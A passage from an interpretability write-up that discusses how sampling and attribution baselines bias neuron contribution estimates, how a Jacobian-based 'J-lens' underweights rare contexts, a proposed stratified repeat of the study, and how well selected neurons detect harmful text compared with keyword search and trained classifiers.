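Sampling large contributions may be the right emphasis for explaining a model's behaviour. Tigges and colleagues found that the model depends more on a neuron's stronger firings, and that those firings are easier to describe precisely. A sample of large contributions will therefore make neurons look cleaner than a sample of all their firings. Whether that counts as bias depends on whether the claim is about the neuron's main effects or everything it does.

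The resting level can enter as well. Arora and colleagues trace circuits with gradient-based attribution, which uses the slope of the model's output with respect to each neuron's activation. A simple attribution score is

contribution = (activation − baseline) × slope

With a baseline of zero, a neuron that outputs 5 on every token gets credit on every token where the slope isn't zero. Using the neuron's mean as the baseline removes this credit, but it also makes a neuron that is almost always active for a good reason seem to contribute little.

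The J-lens also gives more weight to common contexts, because it averages over positions in text. If a vector promotes "rook" only in passages about chess, and these supply 1% of the positions, the effect appears in the average at a hundredth of its strength. A second concept could therefore go unnoticed. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also report that some positions have very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. Their revised lens groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and learns a weight for each. In practice, it mostly discards the groups that give poor results. Noise could hide a real second concept or add a false one, so we can't tell from this problem alone whether 1% is too low or too high.

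A repeat of the study could sample neurons evenly within bands of activation frequency, then sample strong and weak firings of each neuron separately. If the share of mixed contributions stayed near 1% in every band, for both strong and weak firings, the result would not depend on the neurons that fire most often or on the strongest firings.

Even a perfect contribution score would not show when a neuron fires, which anyone using the neuron as a detector needs to know. In Part 2, Shone and Dunlap wanted neurons that detect harmful text, and chose them using the passages that activated each neuron most strongly and automated descriptions, as well as J-lens results. These neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.
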